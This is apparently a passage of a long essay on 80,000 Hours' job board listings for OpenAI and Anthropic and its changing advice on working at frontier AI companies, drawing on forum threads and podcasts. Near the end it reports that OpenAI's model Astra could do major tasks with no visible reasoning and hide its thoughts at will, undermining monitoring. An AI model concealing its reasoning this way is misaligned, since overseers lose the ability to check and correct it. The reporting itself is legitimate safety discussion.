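The teams' later history only partly answers Barnes's tests. Gizmodo's *'This Will Be a Stressful Job'* reported that OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year for a head of preparedness, whose programme sat inside the safety systems department. Barnes had treated Preparedness and Safety Systems as separate teams and had been warier of Safety Systems. The advertisement was for someone to "expand, strengthen, and guide" the programme, so its stated goal had not obviously weakened. For Alignment Science, FirstIn's *OpenAI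 hiring trends*, which tracks job advertisements, showed a "Researcher, Alignment" post still open in August 2026 after two years. A vacancy that old is weak evidence about what the team does, or even about whether OpenAI is trying to fill it.

OpenAI has continued to publish safety research, so it is unlikely that all its safety teams would fail the publication test. But Barnes meant the test to apply to each team separately, and he did not revisit either test in his August 2024 update. Changes to the job card show that 80,000 Hours has since justified the listings on other grounds.

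### How the job card changed

When Raemon posted, the OpenAI card had a short, neutral description. Peter Barnett commented under the post that it gave "far too positive an impression", and Barnes admitted that he had neglected to update it. He changed it on 5 July and again by 8 August. By March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* page had replaced those versions and was far more critical.

| Version | On the jobs | On the company |
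|---|---|---|
| Before the post | No statement about which jobs 80,000 Hours recommended | A "leading" company, in the news over its safety work; link to "considerations" about working at one |
| 5 July 2024 | "We recommend specific positions"; other jobs not necessarily recommended | Still "leading"; same link, but no mention of the news |
| 8 August 2024 | "We post specific opportunities"; other positions not necessarily recommended | A "frontier" company; link to "concerns about doing harm"; a note on its HR practices |
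| March 2026 | Almost no roles recommended; confidence only in safety and security ones | "Concerns about OpenAI's track record on safety and responsible development" |

The July version followed suggestions from calebp and Barnett, and included a concession that readers might take the listing of one job as approval of others. It did not help readers considering one of the listed jobs, and it was briefly less informative about OpenAI because Barnes had removed the only reference to the news.

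In August Barnes made further concessions. He changed "recommend" to "post", which weakened the endorsement even of the jobs on the board, although the FAQ still describes a listing as an endorsement of the role. He also replaced "leading" with "frontier", which he took from a draft by Raemon, who thought "leading" conferred status. He added the reference to harm to the cards for Anthropic and Google DeepMind too. The note on HR practices linked to a Washington Post article about clauses that stopped staff from talking to regulators. Neel Nanda thought this was the wrong article, because he would have warned a friend first about OpenAI's threats to equity that people had already earned.

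Barnes kept the text short so that people would notice it and read further. This concern had some basis, since Linda Linsefors wrote on 24 July that she could not find the disclaimer at all and that it should be obvious to someone skimming the page. On LessWrong she had considered telling people not to trust 80,000 Hours' advice until it put warnings on the board. Raemon called the August text an improvement, but it still lacked the warning he most wanted, that applicants should not take even the safety roles at face value.

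The March 2026 card was much closer to his view of the company. But 80,000 Hours kept the safety and security listings because, it said, OpenAI might create AGI within the next decade, and such work could then be extremely important. It also invited anyone with an offer from OpenAI to ask for careers advice. The argument for keeping the listings relies much less on OpenAI's good faith than Barnes's 2024 reply did, but it leaves open whether safety staff would have any influence when it mattered.

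### Other ways to run the board

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed dividing the board into a section only for jobs at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind and a larger one for any job that might do good. If 80,000 Hours kept only the larger list, he thought it should rename the list and move it off its website, because otherwise it was lending its reputation to employers it did not trust. He argued that working somewhere to help the organisation succeed is very different from taking a job there despite its aims, and that job seekers can't see that difference in a single list.

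Habryka worried about treating readers as unsophisticated. He liked the idea of sections, but mainly wanted 80,000 Hours to recommend the jobs it judged best and be blunt about the employers. His draft for the OpenAI card compared working there to joining "a large tobacco company" in the hope of reducing the harm it does, and advised against every role outside safety and computer security. Cotton-Barratt objected that a company might treat a job board that described it this way as hostile, and that people hired through the board might then feel they had to hide how they found the job. Habryka replied that 80,000 Hours should accept any retaliation and certainly should not tell people to hide anything.

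Habryka's and Cotton-Barratt's drafts were fairly close. Cotton-Barratt kept the tobacco comparison but added that thoughtful people disagree about whether to slow AI down. Rohin Shah then pointed out that this paragraph would apply equally to Anthropic, and Cotton-Barratt said he would keep Habryka's separate passage on OpenAI's conduct. Applicants would have learned far more from either draft than from the card Barnes published that August.

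A user called Elizabeth raised a problem that better wording would not solve. Even if some people could do useful safety work at OpenAI, she argued, the company is so famous that anyone who learns of its safety jobs only from 80,000 Hours is probably not one of them. The listing might instead persuade someone who already knew about OpenAI and was hesitating, because they trusted 80,000 Hours. She asked Barnes who would both do good work at OpenAI and need the job board to get there. He did not answer her in the thread.

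Jeff Kaufman defended the general policy. He argued that the right person in the right job can do a lot of good even at an organisation that does great harm, so the board should list a job if it could be among the best options for somebody, given some plausible set of values and beliefs. He also rejected Elizabeth's view that holding employees' earned pay hostage should disqualify an employer. He argued that bad treatment is a reason to think hard, but that a badly paid government post may still be worth taking. Elizabeth replied that low pay is visible in the advertisement, whereas OpenAI had misled people about the terms of the job.

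However, Kaufman largely gave way on Elizabeth's original question. He was not convinced that showing people OpenAI's safety jobs improved anyone's plans, and he did not object to dropping the listings for that reason, though he saw little harm in keeping them. Elizabeth had left security jobs out of her question because a security specialist might never think of applying to OpenAI. These are also the jobs for which Barnes had the better argument and Raemon had made his concession, so the thread as a whole supports the security listings more strongly than the safety ones.

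Barnes later explained more of the policy in EA Forum replies, collected under *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*. The board does not post capabilities roles at frontier AI companies. It also does not post jobs that staff think are harmful in the hope that a reader will do less damage than the next candidate, which he called "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It might list a job in which the average recruit would make things worse but a user of the board would make them better, because users typically know about EA. He could not think of an example. Raemon had argued that even most people in EA were not equipped to work at OpenAI.

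Barnes's assumption about users also became less secure in 2025, when 80,000 Hours started a YouTube channel for a general audience. A forum commenter followed the links from its first long video and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The article on whether to work at such companies was much harder to find. The commenter suggested requiring people to go through the article, or answer a few questions, before seeing those jobs.

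### What readers understand and what the board lists now

Cotton-Barratt had in mind a survey of whether the board's visitors see listings as endorsements. The results could have changed both his mind and Kaufman's. Kaufman said he would favour a divided board if many readers turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers.

The closest thing to such a survey was an earlier Twitter poll by Yonatan Cale, another participant in the thread. It asked whether people knew that the board mixed jobs with a direct impact and jobs meant to build career capital. Of the 140 voters, 55% said they had not known and thought it was important. The voters were self-selected and the poll did not ask about employers, so it is not a substitute for Cotton-Barratt's survey. Still, it suggests that many followers of EA had misread the board in a related way. Cale considered the problem mostly solved after 80,000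 Hours made changes in 2023, but wrote in August 2026 that the board was misleading again. Barnes has argued that the board's layout and FAQ let it include career-capital jobs without much risk of misunderstanding.

In March 2026 the board listed 30 OpenAI vacancies, under a label limiting them to safety, policy and security. That is a small part of the company's hiring, as FirstIn counted 749 open jobs at OpenAI in August. It is odd that the label included policy, because on the same page 80,000 Hours expressed confidence only in safety and security roles. More recently, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed an OpenAI research job on the safety of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. That board takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers organisation, Probably Good.

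The board as a whole has meanwhile moved further towards AI. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

The board lists 38 vacancies at Anthropic, under the same label. Ellen had counted 33 in July 2024, when Raemon thought the case against listing Anthropic was less clear than the case against OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page now describes the frontier companies as "gambling with our future". It advises readers to take a safety role at one only if they have a confident case for its impact compared with their other options, and have tested that case on other people. It also links to the podcast's interviews with Olah, DasSarma and Joseph.

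## Whether to advise people to work at frontier AI companies

That condition for taking a safety role is stricter than the advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the 80,000 Hours career review that the job cards linked to in 2024. 80,000 Hours published the review in June 2023 and substantially rewrote it in August 2024. The recommendation at the top was "it's complicated" in both versions, but the advice below it became much more cautious.

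### What changed in the 2024 revision

In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that advancing AI capabilities was, overall, "probably harmful". It also thought that many jobs doing so, especially junior ones, would do no harm and could do good, and it guessed that it was sometimes right to recommend them. It thought that a careful leading company might be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. It also expected career capital to matter more than the work itself for people early in their careers, since they have little effect either way. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 version, took the same position in February 2024 when he defended listing jobs outside safety.

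80,000 Hours decided to update the review in May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. Announcing the new version for the organisation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) wrote that events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about these jobs, and that it also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should take them.

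In 2024, 80,000 Hours said that the "overwhelming majority" of roles at frontier AI companies probably speed up progress towards the systems it fears. In 2023 it had warned mainly about work on training very large models more efficiently, and about marketing, commercialisation and fundraising. The 2024 list of jobs to avoid also covers product, design, communications, HR, sales and operations. Both versions make an exception for people who "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good. The chance to shape a company's approach to safety, which 80,000 Hours had counted among the advantages in 2023, became a bonus that "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

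It also became more willing to distinguish between companies. In 2023, it found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all "reasonably inclined towards safety" and declined to say which was best. In the revision, it gave reasons to doubt OpenAI's leadership and cited AI Lab Watch, a website that ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second on avoiding extreme risks.

80,000 Hours based the review partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts. In the first, it asked the 22 people it considered best informed, whom it knew to hold a range of views, whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. Eleven sent written answers. These show that informed people disagree, but the group was too small and selectively chosen to show how many take each side. 80,000 Hours had run a second survey by June 2023 and a third by August 2024,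 but the review doesn't give their questions, respondents or results, so readers can't tell whether expert opinion changed after the events at OpenAI.

Wiblin described a similar split in April 2024, when he interviewed Zvi Mowshowitz, author of the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, for 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. Wiblin said that the people 80,000 Hours consults usually agree a fair amount on career questions. On whether to work at leading AI companies, however, they were "all across the map", and some thought it insane not to take basically any role at one.

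### Speeding AI up and making it safer

80,000 Hours' main argument against these jobs is that they probably leave everyone less time to reduce the risks from very powerful, general AI. The companies are trying to build such AI, and competition pushes them to do it quickly. Anyone who helps one of them succeed, whether by improving its models or by winning it customers and investors, probably makes such AI arrive sooner. 80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful" but does not think it settles every case.

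Jobs at frontier AI companies differ in how much they accelerate AI progress. 80,000 Hours thinks building ever larger models contributes most. Adapting finished models and making products from them contributes less, although good products attract the investment that pays for the next model.

Going slower could also backfire. If researchers hold back while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, a later developer could use all those chips to advance very suddenly, which researchers call a hardware overhang. Safety researchers would then have less time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to study. Wiblin put to Mowshowitz the related argument that alignment research was going better than five years earlier, partly because researchers could see more clearly what they were dealing with. Mowshowitz answered that people could not claim both that progress was good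 and that it had to wait for better models. Both claims can be true if better models made the progress possible. But that would show only that some past acceleration was useful, and further acceleration might not be.

Other jobs are aimed at particular dangers. 80,000 Hours recommends alignment research, some governance work, designing a company's policies for releasing models safely, and information security. A person in one of these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is increasing it, and working there may give them access to stronger models, more compute and better collaborators.

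Some alignment research also advances AI capabilities. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does.

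The forum commenter who followed the job links from 80,000 Hours' first long YouTube video was less optimistic, arguing that a lot of safety work at the companies had helped them ship products and that this was more likely in a commercial setting than at a university. The commenter, an academic, also thought that company jobs had drawn researchers and funders away from universities, leaving fewer independent critics and government advisers. Because this loss arises only when many people make the same choice, it is a stronger objection to 80,000 Hours' general advice than to any individual's decision. The evidence for the loss is one participant's impression of the field.

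### Career capital and pressure on employees

80,000 Hours still believes that working at a frontier AI company gives many people some of the best career capital available for work on AI safety. Employees learn how the most capable models work, meet the people shaping them and gain an impressive credential.

One respondent to the first survey used numbers to defend taking even a capabilities job for these benefits. About 6,000 authors attended the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so one more researcher would increase that number by 1/6,000, while the same person might later lead a critical new area of AI safety. But Mowshowitz thought only hundreds of people, or perhaps low thousands, were directly advancing the frontier in actively dangerous ways. If there are 500, one more adds 1/500, twelve times the respondent's figure. The respondent also conceded that part of the reasoning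 did not apply to "big actors" such as major labs and funders. 80,000 Hours is not in the position of a single job seeker either, because it advises thousands of people.

80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends trying hard to find the experience elsewhere, but it won't say the argument is always wrong.

Mowshowitz rejected the idea of career capital more broadly. He thought that people with real skills could simply build things and get into the right places, and that spending years acquiring a reputation changes a person's values. He argued that billionaires would do far more good if they still acted on the principles they had when they started their companies, and that an employee who leaves after three years would often have different values than when they joined.

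80,000 Hours takes a milder version of this worry seriously. Most employees who praise a company's work will be honest, but its staff already believe in its decisions, so a newcomer hears a biased sample of opinion. High pay, often with rewards for staying longer, makes it hard to leave. Governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former employee who still has a financial stake in the company. A company may also restrict what people say after they leave, as OpenAI did with its non-disparagement agreements.

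80,000 Hours advises employees to resist these pressures by keeping friends outside the company, saving enough money to quit and noticing if their role changes. Mowshowitz thought that even well-meaning people should not trust themselves to carry out such plans. 80,000 Hours also thinks the jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to social pressure, but this is difficult to judge in oneself.

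The career review links to Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which describes his move from 80,000 Hours' largest donor to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but also that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. There is no sign that they changed anything. Still, two weeks before he started at Anthropic, he was consulting the company about a post on the ethics of working there.

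### Why 80,000 Hours rejects the replaceability argument

Some people defend taking harmful jobs by arguing that the companies have plenty of applicants, so somebody else would do the work anyway. In 2024, 80,000 Hours added a section on replaceability that gave several reasons to think this argument is weak. A job offer is evidence that a person will do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and it sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

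The first two reasons apply equally to useful work. A talented safety researcher will also do better than the next candidate and add to the total. Rejecting the replaceability argument therefore makes the choice of role more important, but it doesn't mean people should avoid the companies altogether.

### The case against nearly all of these jobs

Mowshowitz told Wiblin that 80,000 Hours' guidelines were "very wrong". He did not object to people taking safety jobs at a company if they had checked that it was doing real safety work. He would also consider a job at Anthropic reasonable for someone who investigated it independently and was willing to quit immediately if asked to do something bad. But he called it "indefensible and insane" to help OpenAI or DeepMind build more capable models, while believing this to be dangerous, in order to gain career capital or be a good influence on the company.

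Wiblin did not defend such jobs. He said he had no very strong view and that people should think about the question for themselves. Four months later, the revised review was closer to Mowshowitz's position than the version he had attacked, because it warned against most jobs outside safety, governance and security. Mowshowitz and 80,000 Hours still differ mainly on whether someone may knowingly do harmful work now to do more good later. Mowshowitz says no, and 80,000 Hours says it is wary but cannot rule it out.

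80,000 Hours featured his argument again when *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) included it among 15 highlights from the show, advertised as his case against working at AI companies "except in some safety roles". The review also lists his interview as further listening, alongside those with Joseph and Karnofsky.

Mowshowitz called himself a moderate, because others think that people should have nothing to do with the companies. In the 2025 discussion of the YouTube channel, a commenter whom others addressed as Geoffrey called the AI industry "evil and reckless". He wanted people in EA to denounce it and warn talented young people not to work in it. He said he had never seen a principled argument that anyone could keep AI far smarter than people aligned with human values over the long term. If nobody can, he argued, all safety research at companies trying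 to build such AI is safetywashing, and it increases the danger by making people feel secure.

Another user, JackM, replied that there were genuine proposals, such as using aligned AI systems to help oversee and align more powerful ones, and that he wanted people who worried about extinction to hold these jobs. Neither of them could show whether alignment was possible, but Geoffrey's conclusion requires being very confident that it isn't. If alignment research has even a moderate chance of succeeding, some of it is worth doing, and the question becomes whether to do it inside the companies. Moral stigma could make it harder for the companies to hire, but it would probably most deter conscientious applicants, the people JackM wanted there.

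### Karnofsky's case for working inside

In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky acknowledged that many people consider his job at Anthropic "just inherently unethical". He thought they wrongly imagined a race in which every company would like to slow down but keeps going to beat the others. Some rivals may not care about the risks, he said, and if Anthropic withdrew, they could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier.

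This is a replaceability argument about a whole company. It avoids some of 80,000 Hours' objections to the version about individual employees, because Karnofsky also claims that Anthropic does things its replacement would not. Anthropic can develop cheap safety measures for other companies to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. There is some evidence that other companies copy Anthropic. 80,000 Hours believes that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within about a year. But a company that copies a policy may not keep to it under pressure.

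Karnofsky's description of the rivals also seems less well supported than it did in 2025. Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since signed a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signing commits them to little, and they asked for the means of pacing AI, not for a slowdown. Even so, leaders who want that option while continuing to compete fit the picture Karnofsky rejected somewhat better than his own.

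### The advice in 2026

Career capital takes years to pay off, so it is worth less if the most important period in AI arrives soon. Shorter timelines also strengthen the argument about acceleration. 80,000 Hours had considered AGI by 2030 plausible since March 2025, but in the version of the review online in September 2026, it still said that the companies could succeed "potentially in the next few decades".

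Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours' co-founder, addressed the first of these effects in a 2026 podcast interview. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he advised people to ask when their own impact will peak, rather than exactly when AGI will arrive. He argued that there was still time to invest in a better position on all but the most extreme views. He discussed arguments for and against taking jobs at frontier AI companies, and stressed the influence of peers and the need to keep questioning one's own motives.

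Wiblin was more urgent in October, in a solo episode called *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work*. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a roundup of 80,000 Hours' recent output, summarizes the episode. Wiblin asked all staff at AI companies to consider whether their current role was their best opportunity to do good, and to move if it wasn't. Many technical staff, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, believed that companies could hand AI research over entirely to AI systems as early as 2027, or in 2028 or 2029. Those systems would then build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Wiblin told employees who believed this to make sure their work either delayed the process or made it less likely to go disastrously wrong.

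He gave eight changes in the situation as reasons and acknowledged that all were debatable. Helping to advance capabilities looked worse than before, especially where it brought recursive self-improvement closer, and the need for people to help with purely commercial work kept shrinking. He thought it unproductive to patch the visible symptoms of deeper problems that nobody was solving. Safety tests needed to become much more credible to stop misleading the public. Developers would probably lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning unless they made a big effort to preserve that ability. Slowing frontier AI development had become "unambiguously necessary", and working towards it was a huge new opportunity. Staff had less and less time to organise as a group, and some should consider new openings outside the companies.

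The evidence for these points varies. On monitoring, Wiblin had gone through OpenAI's own published results for its model Astra in an earlier episode. They showed that Astra could do major tasks with no visible reasoning and hide its thoughts at will, which a company has little reason to exaggerate. The dates for automated research are forecasts by people in the industry, who may share the same biases. The forecasts later gained some outside support from METR, an independent group that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. By 80,000 Hours' account, METR found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report.

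Wiblin had told Mowshowitz in 2024 that he had no strong view on capabilities and commercial jobs, but he had since moved most of the way to Mowshowitz's position. He still did not tell everyone to leave, and he assumed that most company staff listening to the show were already trying to improve things. His plan to organise employees is incompatible with Geoffrey's, because it only makes sense if some of the people who worry about AI stay at the companies. His appeal was to people who already had these jobs, and it did not withdraw the advice that some readers should apply for them.

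One recent resignation shows that insiders can influence public debate but may also speed up AI development. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the main stage of building a large model, so his research was close to the work that 80,000 Hours thinks speeds up AI development most. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that his post drew 159 million views and pushed the risk of human extinction to the centre of public discussion. In the career review, 80,000 Hours had warned that in many cases resigning would probably make no difference. Coxon's resignation got attention partly because he had worked at the companies, but he had first spent three years helping them build more powerful models.

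Later that autumn Wiblin recommended pressuring the companies, from inside or outside, as a career in itself. He accused OpenAI of firing three safety researchers on weak or non-existent evidence, and Google DeepMind of having staff sign lifelong promises not to criticise Google. Both practices would make it riskier for employees to organise or speak out, which he had asked them to do. On work outside the companies, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, told Rodriguez that many new watchdog organisations could attract funding but lacked people willing to build them.

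Wiblin thought pressure could work because fierce competition for talent forces the companies "to try to seem like the good guys". In 2024, kyriacos had relied on a similar idea when he complained that podcast interviews made people want to work at OpenAI. If the companies need a good reputation to recruit, an interview or job listing that improves it also makes them a little harder to pressure.
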